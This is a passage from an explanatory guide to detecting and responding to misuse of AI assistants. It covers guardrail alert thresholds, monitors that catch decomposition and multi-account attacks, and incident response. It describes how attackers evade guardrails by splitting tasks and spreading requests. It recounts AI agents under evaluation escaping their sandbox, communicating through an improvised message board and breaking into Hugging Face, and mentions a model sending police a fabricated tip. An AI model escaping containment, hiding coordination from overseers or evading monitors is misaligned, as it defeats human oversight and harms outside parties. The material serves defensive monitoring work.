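Analysts may judge the alerts they do read fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of an operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem 83% of the time, but could rarely give a correct justification. The study is small, but it suggests that an analyst's closing note isn't proof of why an alert was harmless.

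*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines alert fatigue in measurable terms. One sign is that the share of alerts left undecided exceeds what the organization can tolerate. Another is too high a rate of harmless alerts judged malicious. Operators can easily track the share left undecided. If 12 alerts arrive each day and staff can read only 10, the unread alerts will number 60 after a month.

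### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold shortens the delay but takes more staff time. An operator can compare the two in dollars. Suppose each false alert costs the company $100 in analyst time, each hour of an undetected attack costs $200, and one attack occurs each month, adding 5 firings an hour.

| Rule | False alerts a month | Hours to detect the attack | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
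| Poisson limit, 20 | 12 | 4.2 | $2,050 |
| Poisson limit, 21 | 6.5 | 5.7 | $1,790 |
| Poisson limit, 22 | 3.3 | 8.2 | $1,970 |
| Poisson limit, 25 | 0.3 | 29 | $5,870 |
| CUSUM, 20 | At most 0.6 | About 8 | About $1,700 |

The best Poisson limit is 21, but the CUSUM costs slightly less. If an undetected attack cost $1,000 an hour instead, the best Poisson limit would be 19, with about 22 false alerts a month, and the company should also lower the CUSUM's alert level.

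The harm from a missed attack is the hardest number to estimate, but an operator can try a low and a high figure and see whether the best threshold changes much. The best threshold also depends on how often attacks happen. With one attack a month and a threshold of 22, fewer than one alert in four is real, so staff may come to expect false alarms.

Staff time limits how many alerts the company can handle, even if a comparison of costs favors more. Suppose its analyst can investigate ten alerts a day. With the fraud trainers included, the rule of three firings a day on one account already produces about nine, of which five are correct. That leaves about one a day for all the service-wide rules combined. If the cheapest threshold produces more than that, the company has to hire someone, improve the guardrail or accept slower detection.

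Staff can also rank the alerts and read from the top until they run out of time. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of network and computer alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* Their score combines five features of an alert, including its severity and how many other alerts the same machine caused at about the same time. The most useful feature was how many different rules the machine had triggered within an hour.

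In the set with the smallest share of real attacks, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 when the researchers sorted by severity alone. In another set, the top tenth contained 50 of the 51 true alerts, compared with about eight when sorted by severity. This suggests giving priority to accounts that trigger several guardrail categories, though nobody has shown that the same weights would work for guardrails.

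Only one of the eight sets contained ordinary activity from a real company. Uetz and colleagues didn't test whether ranking reduces fatigue, and they note that analysts who distrust a ranking may keep checking the alerts at the bottom. The best version has to wait about 30 minutes before ranking an alert, because it uses alerts that arrive afterwards. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, average ranking performance fell by 17%.

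## Attacks that set off few alerts

The alert rules described so far depend on the guardrail reacting to an attack in some way. Suppose an attacker wants 60 harmful answers from the small-business assistant. If one account asks for them openly, the guardrail fires about 48 times, and the account triggers the three-a-day rule within its first few requests. The attacker can avoid this by finding wording the guardrail misses, asking for each answer in harmless-looking pieces, or spreading the requests over many accounts.

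### How an attack stays quiet

A guardrail can miss a whole class of wordings, and prompts that use them then never appear in a log of blocks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Such filters work against computer-generated jailbreaks, which often contain near-gibberish, but the test used jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The filter's measure of improbability flagged no prompts in 3,000 runs, 346 of which ended in a successful jailbreak.

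Harm can also come from a combination of requests. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere. If the invented guardrail fires on such questions at its usual false positive rate of 0.2%, an attacker who asks 60 of them has an 89% chance of causing no firings.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting up a question helps an attacker. They wrote 50 difficult biology questions that models with safety training usually refuse. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. When a weaker model split up each question and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the increase is large.

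Finally, the requests can come from accounts that the operator cannot link. If 60 accounts each send one openly harmful request, the guardrail still fires about 48 times, but never more than once on any account. A rule on the service's total firings would detect this if the requests all arrived in the same hour, but if they were spread over a month, they would add fewer than two firings a day to the usual 280.

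Attackers can combine these methods. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets. Separate software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from different sessions.

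### How a stateful monitor works

To detect such an attack, a monitor has to remember requests that did not cause a firing. The system that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built does this across all accounts, in five steps:

1. **Score the request.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they look from 0 to 1.
2. **Store a representation.** Another model turns the text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
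3. **Group it with related requests.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests. The new request joins the nearest cluster, or starts its own if none is close enough.
4. **Score the group.** The system adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster.
5. **Escalate.** If the sum passes a threshold, or the new request looks suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

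Suppose an operator reviews a single request only if it scores at least 0.8, and a cluster only if its five highest scores add up to at least 1.8. Five accounts each send a request that scores 0.4, too low to be reviewed alone. If all five requests are in the same cluster, the fifth brings the sum to 2.0, and the language model reviews them together.

Clustering also keeps the system fast. The system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every stored request, and it rarely calls the slower language model. About 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay. However, the operator has to store information about everyone's requests, which creates a privacy problem that a later section covers.

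To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack that spread hacking exercises over separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about 20% of the time, but caught nearly every attack that used harmless-looking steps within one conversation. The stateful monitor caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor. It also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar wordings on several accounts.

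The advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. Their streams contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one, while the invented deployment has 999 harmless requests per hostile request. A real operator should therefore expect a smaller benefit than in the test, and should measure it on traffic with a realistic share of attacks.

### Detection rates and false positives

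When an operator can link requests to an account, a monitor can read that account's history. The simplest monitor reads only the latest requests, so an attacker can evade it by sending many harmless requests after the suspicious ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge the user from those.

They report the results as AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random hostile case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guardrail model they had trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. An operator can't tell from an AUC how many false alerts to expect, and mixing in harmless requests could still raise false positives substantially for every classifier they tested.

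TwinGate (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) works without any account information. It makes two embeddings of each request. It uses the first to recognize near-copies of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict as before, so that a popular harmless question does not start causing blocks. The second comes from a model trained to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful goal, even if the pieces are about different subjects. TwinGate blocks a new request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any stored request.

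In tests, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A goal counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one of its pieces. In one test, the first block came on average at piece 2.65, so an attacker usually got one or two answers before it. An automated attack tool succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Attackers who had a full copy of the system to practise on succeeded 18% of the time.

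If the hypothetical deployment faced one decomposition attack a day, a guardrail with a 0.2% false positive rate would wrongly block about 260 requests for every attack it caught.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on single conversations between a user and an agent, including 582 decomposition attacks. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6% of the attacks, while one that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4%.

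A 10% false positive rate is more than the invented deployment could handle. If its 100,000 daily requests formed 20,000 conversations, that rate would produce about 2,000 false flags a day, but its analyst can investigate only ten alerts.

The monitors' flags were also poorly timed. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. It did in only 16.6% of attacks for the monitor that read the whole conversation, and in 49.5% for the best monitor. Most of the other flags came too early. An early flag can stop an attack, but it gives an analyst less evidence that there was an attack.

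Success on decomposition attacks did not carry over to prompt injections. The monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on injections because it judged the user's tasks as a whole, and the user had done nothing wrong. A version that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of injections within the 10% budget.

Pratap and colleagues got a much worse result. They ran a monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations with six openly available models. The monitor raised an alarm in only 306 (12.1%) of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, and in 523 (15.1%) of the other 3,474. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore about 0.8, so an alarm slightly lowered the odds that a jailbreak had succeeded.

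| Test | What the monitor could read | What counted as a catch | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues | One user's 30 most suspicious requests | Judging the user hostile | AUC 0.86 | Reported as a curve |
| TwinGate | Every request, without account details | Blocking at least one piece of a harmful goal | Over 76% | Under 0.2% of harmless requests |
| Pramod and colleagues | One whole conversation | Any flag during an attack | 95.6% | At most 10% of harmless conversations |
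| Pratap and colleagues | One conversation, scored turn by turn | An alarm in a conversation that ended in a jailbreak | 12.1% | 15.1% of other conversations |

### Why the results differ

Pratap and colleagues audited a monitor with a published success rate of 93%. Its developers had not specified how to combine evidence from several turns, so the auditors used a CUSUM, the running total that an earlier section applied to hourly firings. A CUSUM rises only if individual turns look more suspicious than ordinary ones, so it stays near zero when every turn of an attack is polite. A model that reads the whole conversation at once can still detect such an attack.

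The auditors scored half of the conversations with a keyword list and half with a language model, and reported only the combined result. A keyword list can't detect a paraphrased intention, so the language model alone may have done better than 12%.

The attacks also differed. Pratap and colleagues used persona and role-play prompts from public collections, and they suggest that the individual steps in the attacks behind the 93% figure were more suspicious. The results from Pramod and colleagues support this explanation. They built their decomposition attacks from DecomposedHarm, the collection also used for the 93% figure, and a monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78% of the attacks. Because the 93% and 95.6% figures rest partly on the same material, they are not independent evidence that such monitors work.

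The false positive rates measure different things too. Pratap and colleagues counted any conversation without a successful jailbreak as clean. But they calculated the attack success rate over all 6,000 conversations, which suggests that every conversation was an attempted attack. Many of the 523 alarms counted as false may have been correct detections of failed attacks. The 15.1% rate shows that the monitor could not tell successful attacks from failed ones, but it is a poor estimate of how often the monitor would flag ordinary customers.

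The 12% figure is probably too low for a monitor that reads whole conversations with a capable model, and 95.6% is probably too high against attackers who take care over each step. An operator can find out which is closer by testing a monitor on attacks whose individual messages the operator's guardrail allows.

### The limit when accounts cannot be linked

Better monitors may narrow these gaps, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that one will remain. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of information, and three accounts each ask for one. The accounts could belong to a single attacker or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, and the requests, their timing and the account details are the same in both cases.

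Any monitor that reads only this stream must treat the two worlds alike. Allowing all three requests gives the attacker in the first world everything needed, but blocking one of them blocks a harmless stranger in the second. A more capable model can't solve this, because anything it computes from the stream is the same in both worlds.

The paper calculates what protection costs in the simplest case, where the attacker gets one try and harmless users ask for the same pieces from equally unfamiliar accounts. For one task, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is:

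Success rate = max(0, 1 − B ÷ d)

Here, d is the number of harmless requests for the least requested piece, and B is the average number of harmless requests the operator is willing to block. Suppose harmless users make 50 requests for the first piece, 20 for the second and 8 for the third. The operator can stop the attacker for certain, while blocking the fewest harmless requests, by blocking every request for the third piece, including the 8 harmless ones. If the operator will block only 4 on average, the attacker succeeds half the time.

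Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested this with 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task, and 11,393 harmless requests for the pieces. They required each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The best practical defence within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. Adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked almost nothing within those limits. Bowen Sun led the work on both TwinGate and this paper, so hostility to TwinGate is unlikely to explain its poor result.

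Even a defence with exact information about which piece each request supplied could stop every attack only by blocking 22% of the harmless requests for those pieces. If such harmless requests made up 2% of traffic in the invented deployment, the defence would wrongly block about 450 requests a day, more than twice as many as the existing guardrail does.

The argument is weaker when harmless users are easy to recognize. If harmless users keep returning to established accounts while attackers use new ones, an operator can treat new accounts more strictly. In the most favourable case, when attackers had only one attempt, an ideal defence stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. But attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% of the time with sixteen.

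The limit also depends on how many harmless people want the same information. Sun, Zhao and colleagues selected tasks for which they had at least ten harmless versions of each request, and there is no public data on how often harmless requests are that common in real traffic. When they included only one harmless request for each hostile one, attackers facing the best defence within the limits succeeded 40% of the time on the first attempt and 84% of the time within five attempts.

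A similar problem arises when someone uses many accounts to copy a model by training another on its answers, a practice known as distillation or model extraction. Harmless groups can look coordinated too, such as a class of students working on the same assignment. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) shows that if a harmless group that looks just like the attackers appears in a given week with probability π, a test with a false alarm rate of at most α can detect the attackers with a probability of at most α ÷ π. With a 1% false alarm rate and a 5% chance of such a group, the test can detect the attackers at most 20% of the time.

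The paper uses this bound only as a rough guide, because its real data did not fit one of the bound's assumptions. It also found that detectors set for a 1% false alarm rate had actual rates from 0.7% to 11.6%, so an operator could easily overestimate how well such a test works.

One weakness of extraction campaigns is that they may need to run for a long time. If their traffic differs even slightly from harmless traffic, a sequential test like Wald's can add up the evidence. The paper estimates the detection time as ln(1 ÷ α) divided by the average evidence gained each week. At a 1% false alarm rate and 0.5 units of evidence a week, detection takes about nine weeks. That may be soon enough to interrupt a campaign that lasts for months, but the test doesn't help against a task that needs only three answers.

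### Identity checks and shared signals

The limit applies to monitors that see only the stream of requests, so operators can respond by using information from other sources. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest measures including reputation, payment, rate limits and reliable links between accounts. Suppose the attacker who wants 60 answers can pass an identity check only three times. Each account then has to send 20 of the requests, so a monitor that checks account histories has many more requests to examine in each one.

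But identity checks affect every customer. If 2% of the harmless customers in the invented deployment lacked the right document or gave up during the check, the company would lose about 100 customers to hinder five hostile ones. It would also have to protect the documents it collected. It could reduce both problems by checking only customers who want riskier features, such as sending bulk email. It could also accept a privacy-preserving credential, which would let a trusted issuer confirm that someone has passed a check without revealing the person's name to the operator.

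Attackers can also buy or steal verified accounts, or pay other people to open them. Even a perfect check of who holds an account doesn't show who receives its answers. Two colleagues with genuine accounts can each ask for half of what they need and share the results.

An attacker can also split a task across providers so that no company sees all the pieces. Providers could respond by sharing signals, such as coded versions of the payment cards or phone numbers behind banned accounts. This would make replacement accounts harder to get, but it would also spread mistakes. If Anthropic had immediately shared the bans it later overturned on appeal, some of those users might have lost access to other services too, and each service would have needed the correction. At a minimum, providers should share only bans that a person has confirmed. Sharing raw firings would be far worse, since most of them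 can be false alarms.

An operator can also limit what people can do with the answers, even without knowing who is working together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention restricted tools and narrower permissions. If the small-business assistant could email only people already in a customer's records, the fake bank email would not have reached sixty strangers, however many accounts the attacker had used to prepare it. But honest businesses would have to wait for someone to approve each new client's address before writing to it.

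## From alert to incident response

In the fake bank email case, three blocks on one account raised an alert, and the analyst who opened it found a fourth request that had got through. The analyst still had to work out who was using the account, stop them, warn the people who received the email, and make sure the same wording would not get through again.

Suppose the account belongs to a florist who has used the assistant for three years, and the night went as follows in the florist's local time:

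| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:55 | Someone signs in from a country where the florist has never signed in before |
| 02:10 | The guardrail blocks the first request for a fake bank email |
| 02:19 | The guardrail blocks the third request, which raises the alert |
| 02:23 | The fourth wording gets through, and the assistant emails sixty people |
| 02:50 | The analyst on duty opens the alert |
| 02:58 | The analyst suspends the account |

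### Triage

Triage is a quick first look at an alert to decide whether it needs a full investigation. Elastic publishes triage steps with its rule for repeated high-confidence blocks, starting with identifying the user whose prompts caused the blocks and checking whether that user should be making such requests. For example, a company that trains staff to spot fraud has an obvious reason to write messages that pose as a bank, but a florist doesn't. The analyst can only make this check if the operator has recorded what its customers do.

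Elastic then recommends looking for other alerts on the account from the past 48 hours. There are none here, so the florist probably hasn't been testing the guardrail for days, but the analyst learns little from this about whoever signed in at 01:55. The analyst should also search for firings that never raised an alert, because someone who stops at two blocks a day can stay below a threshold of three indefinitely, and a patient attacker may have done the early probing last week.

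If the user is a person rather than a script, the time of day can also help. A florist would not usually write to clients at 2:10 a.m., though people travel and some work at night.

The blocks could also come from an authorized test, so the analyst checks the list of red-team accounts and asks whether anyone is testing a new model or policy. An authorized test explains only the activity in its plan. OpenAI's staff faced this problem in June 2026, in a case covered later in this section.

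Nobody has registered a test on the florist's account. The new country, the hour and the break with three years of ordinary requests suggest that someone stole the password. In that situation, Elastic advises tracing which models the account used, the prompts it sent and the responses it received over the last 24 hours. The analyst should phone the florist instead of sending a message through the account, since the thief might read it.

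Examining the account's prompts and responses from the last 24 hours is the closest Elastic's steps come to checking directly whether a harmful request got through. An analyst who skips this and reads only the three blocks would conclude that the guardrail had worked. An ordinary account in the invented deployment sends 20 requests a day, so reading them all takes a few minutes. For a customer that sends 2,000, the analyst can start with requests that came shortly after a block, scored just below the threshold, or used a tool.

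A request that passes the guardrail may still do no harm, because the model may refuse it or the user may never send the email that the model drafted. In this case, the tool log shows sixty deliveries, so the request did cause harm. An analyst with little time could reasonably check that log first, since it also shows whether the harm is continuing.

### What the NIST guidance adds

Elastic's last triage step is to start incident response if the findings call for it. NIST's general guide to incident response, by Nelson and colleagues, advises organizations to set their criteria for an incident beforehand and to account for known false positives when applying them. The company might decide that any harmful message delivered to an outsider is an incident. The florist's case would then qualify immediately, but three blocks with nothing delivered would not.

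Nelson and colleagues also suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected systems, the effect on data, how far the attacker has got, and how easily the organization can recover. They advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. An account with fifty blocks for insults can wait if another account has just sent sixty fraudulent emails, even though the first account caused far more firings.

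The guide is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61. The previous version, from 2012, showed incident response as a separate cycle of work that a separate team carried out. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and usually over in a day or two, while recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their revision therefore spreads the work across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, most of which continue when there is no incident:

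| Function | In the florist's case |
|---|---|
| Govern | Deciding who may suspend a customer at three in the morning |
| Identify | Knowing which tools and keys each account can use |
| Protect | Running the guardrail and the checks at sign-in |
| Detect | Raising the alert and carrying out triage |
| Respond | Suspending the account, saving the logs and warning the recipients |
| Recover | Returning the account to the florist with new credentials |

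The revision leaves out detailed instructions because they change too often and differ too much between organizations. An operator therefore also needs more specific guidance, such as Elastic's list, adapted to its own tools.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance written specifically for AI agents. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of what the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the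 practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action counts as instructed if an attacker told the agent to take it. The florist's case is therefore not a control incident, because the thief told the assistant to send the fake bank email. A case in which an assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice is not one either. Both could still be cybersecurity incidents under NIST's older definition.

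TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. The distinction is useful because an agent that exceeds its instructions needs a different fix from one that obeys the wrong person. But most of the attacks that guardrails detect come from people, and an operator who relied only on the October practices would have no category for them. The piece also objects that the monitoring practices list the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but omit identity records such as access tokens. In the florist's case, the sign-in log showed that someone had stolen the account.

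The agencies' definition of a near-miss is useful for guardrails. It covers an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the assistant tries to open another customer's folder without anyone prompting it to, and the tool-call guardrail blocks it, the firing may record a near-miss. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. They also recommend drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

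MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update Special Publication 800-61 for AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The fake bank email would fit the second part, since it involved misuse of an assistant that technically worked as designed.

### Containment

Containment means stopping an incident from getting worse. The company can choose among several measures, which differ in how many harmless users they affect:

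| Measure | What it stops | What it can miss | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the account | Rapid trial and error | One harmful request that works | Honest users of the account |
| Suspend the account | New requests from it | Replacement accounts and tasks already scheduled | Everyone who shares the account |
| Revoke keys and sessions | Use of stolen access | A thief who still has the password | Software that relies on the same keys |
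| Disable a tool | Harm through that tool | Harmful text in answers | One account, or all 5,000 if the company disables it everywhere |
| Tighten a policy | Similar requests from any account | Wordings that the new policy allows | Anyone whose harmless requests look similar |

For the florist's account, the analyst needs several of these together. Changing the password may leave the thief's open session running, so the analyst also ends all sessions. The thief may have told the assistant to send a second email in the morning, so the analyst cancels scheduled tasks too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed this difficulty with agents. An agent can reach many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. The participants called for more work on revoking credentials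 and on containing an agent based on its permissions.

Tightening a policy for everyone is usually a poor first response to one stolen account. Suppose the company lowers the guardrail's threshold, which raises the detection rate from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 0.2% to 1%. The guardrail would catch ten more harmful requests a day and block about 800 more harmless ones. The lower threshold may be worthwhile for a few hours if many accounts are using the same working jailbreak.

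Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that operators could also suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they don't know how far an incident has spread. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises operators to prepare a decision tree beforehand that covers what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

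An operator might learn more by letting an attacker continue. Nelson and colleagues recommend weighing quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. If the company watched the thief for another hour, it might discover other stolen accounts, but more people might receive fraudulent emails. It could prevent that by holding back every outgoing message while letting the requests continue, provided the thief doesn't notice.

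The analyst opened the alert 31 minutes after it was raised. If the thief had sent a harmful request every three minutes during that time, ten more would have reached the guardrail, with an 89% chance that at least one got through. MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants similarly warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

The company could make the alert pause the account's email tool automatically. The pause would have begun at 02:19, four minutes before the email went out, and few analysts could reliably read an alert and act on it that quickly. Under the rule of three firings a day, nearly four harmless customers a day, almost all of them fraud trainers, would lose the tool until someone reviewed their case. That is a modest disruption if the pause lasts half an hour and the rest of the assistant keeps working. Automatic suspension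 is harder to defend when four in ten alerts are false.

### Saving the evidence

Some containment measures destroy evidence. Deleting the account may delete its conversations, and resetting the assistant may erase instructions that the thief stored in its memory. The analyst should copy the relevant records first if that takes only a moment, and suspend the account instead of deleting it. The company may also need to stop routinely deleting stored text.

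The copy should include both allowed and blocked requests, with their scores and the guardrail and policy versions. It should also include the answers, tool calls, delivery records and sign-ins. An investigator can't count on recreating missing answers by resending the same prompts. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so the model might refuse the fourth wording the next morning even though it complied at 02:23.

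Blocked actions are also evidence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary on the October practices, includes rejected actions and tool calls in its list of material to preserve, to the extent an investigation needs them. For a deployed agent, many of those rejections are guardrail firings.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend recording the investigators' own actions. If the analyst pauses the email tool at 02:52 and forgets to write it down, a colleague may later mistake the pause for a fault or for the thief's work. These notes can name users who may have done something wrong, so only authorized staff should have access. Most incidents never reach a court and may not need formal procedures for handling evidence, but the operator can't always tell at the start which ones will go to court.

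Evidence may be needed long after the event. The TechRadar piece reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. An operator that deletes all its logs after 30 days could not investigate either delay from its own records.

### Repairing the guardrail

The company now has a confirmed example of a harmful request that its guardrail missed. It should find out why before changing anything. If the fourth wording scored 0.78 against a threshold of 0.80, a small adjustment might be enough. If the check timed out, the company has to fix the time-out instead.

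The guardrail may also have lacked the information it needed. An "account verification reminder" is an ordinary message when a bank sends it to its own customers. This one was suspicious because a florist's account sent it in a bank's name to sixty strangers. An input guardrail that reads only the request can't detect this, however carefully the company tunes it. A check on the email tool can compare the sender, the text and the recipients.

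The company should then search older logs for similar requests, since other accounts may have used the same wording without triggering a guardrail. Each match may be a separate incident with its own victims.

To test a repair, the staff can write 40 variants of the missed request, use 20 to develop the new check and hold out the other 20. They also need harmless messages that look similar, such as genuine verification reminders. A check that caught 18 of the 20 held-out variants and blocked 30 of 200 genuine reminders would stop most repeats of the attack, but customers who send such reminders every day would probably demand its removal.

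According to National Law Review, the October practices recommend checking that strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. This is a sensible minimum, but a replay only tests an attack the operator already knows about. A pattern that matches only the fourth wording would pass the replay but miss a fifth wording.

Only cases that a person has confirmed should become training examples. In the invented deployment, about 71% of blocked requests were harmless, so a classifier retrained with all of them labelled as attacks would learn to repeat its mistakes. Confirmed false positives are useful as examples of what to allow.

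Part of the repair may have nothing to do with the guardrail. Elastic tells responders to find and close the route the attacker used to get in, and to check that each user has only the permissions they need. For the florist, a second sign-in step or a limit on how many strangers an account can email at once might have prevented the incident.

Elastic also recommends using the incident to shorten the average times to detect and respond. Here, the alert came 9 minutes after the first block, and the suspension came 39 minutes after the alert. Halving the 39 minutes would have clearly improved the averages but would not have protected any of the sixty recipients, because the email went out four minutes after the alert. The review should therefore compare the time of the response with the time of the harm. Nelson and colleagues add that staff should often share lessons as soon as they find them,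 without waiting for recovery to finish.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes warning signs that its staff had seen over the previous weeks.

These alerts came from security monitoring of OpenAI's own computers and networks, not from guardrails. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers that normally block such work so that it could measure what the models could do. The people who received the alerts still had to make the same decisions as an analyst with a guardrail alert.

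| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't recognize the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
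| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of a server that supplied the agents with software | Responders took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not yet connect its agents with an outside attack | The agents reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July |
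| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face of the connection |

The decision of 27 June is the most instructive. A hacking test is likely to produce scanning, so the responders had good reason to think the alert had a harmless cause. But they had also found that the agents were using the software server as a message board and as a route into the network, neither of which OpenAI had intended. The evaluation was authorized, but these uses of the server were not. Responders using a triage form whose only question was "Is this an authorized test?" would have missed the difference.

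Stopping the evaluation that day would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, but it might not have prevented the break-in. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and repaired it, and the agents got out through a different flaw the day after the evaluations resumed. A short stop in June, followed by a similar repair, could have ended the same way.

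The October practices recommend checking that containment works before restarting, but replaying the June activity against the July repair would not have revealed the second flaw. A more relevant practice from the same set is to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. An operator who assumed this after 5 July would have wanted a second barrier between the agents and the internet that would hold if the repaired server failed again.

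Information also failed to reach the people who could act on it. One team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. Yet on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board and the significance of the agents' messages. If someone had linked the May observation to the June alert, the leaders would have seen a month of unauthorized activity instead of an isolated scan.

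Nelson and colleagues recommend taking outside reports seriously, such as reports that an organization's own systems are attacking someone else. Hugging Face already had evidence of this kind about OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI approached Hugging Face only as a possible victim. On 20 July, after OpenAI contacted it about the stolen credentials, Hugging Face reported that the name of OpenAI's server had appeared in its own investigation.

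The response was much broader from 20 July onwards. OpenAI blocked the evaluation entirely, cut the research systems' outside access, and removed the software server from that environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family involved was shut down. But on 29 July they found and shut down another version that had seen little use, which shows that operators can't fully contain a model unless they know everywhere it is running.

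OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident. In its tests, the production safeguards would have flagged the models' outputs on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence, because hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym. A guardrail that flags hacking would also fire on agents that stayed inside the test, so it would not have distinguished them from the agents that escaped. A more relevant finding is that OpenAI's "auto-review" system, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

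OpenAI has also claimed that when it later replayed the incident, its monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. If so, staff would have had time to stop the agents. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, after learning what the agents had done. A replay of one incident also can't show how often the monitor would raise false alerts during ordinary tests, or what staff would have done with the alert. They had already received one alert two weeks before the breach and another six days before it.

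OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to an earlier response. It plans to centralize its incident response and is building tools that let responders stop evaluations by task, agent type or workload type.

### Tumbler Ridge and referral to the police

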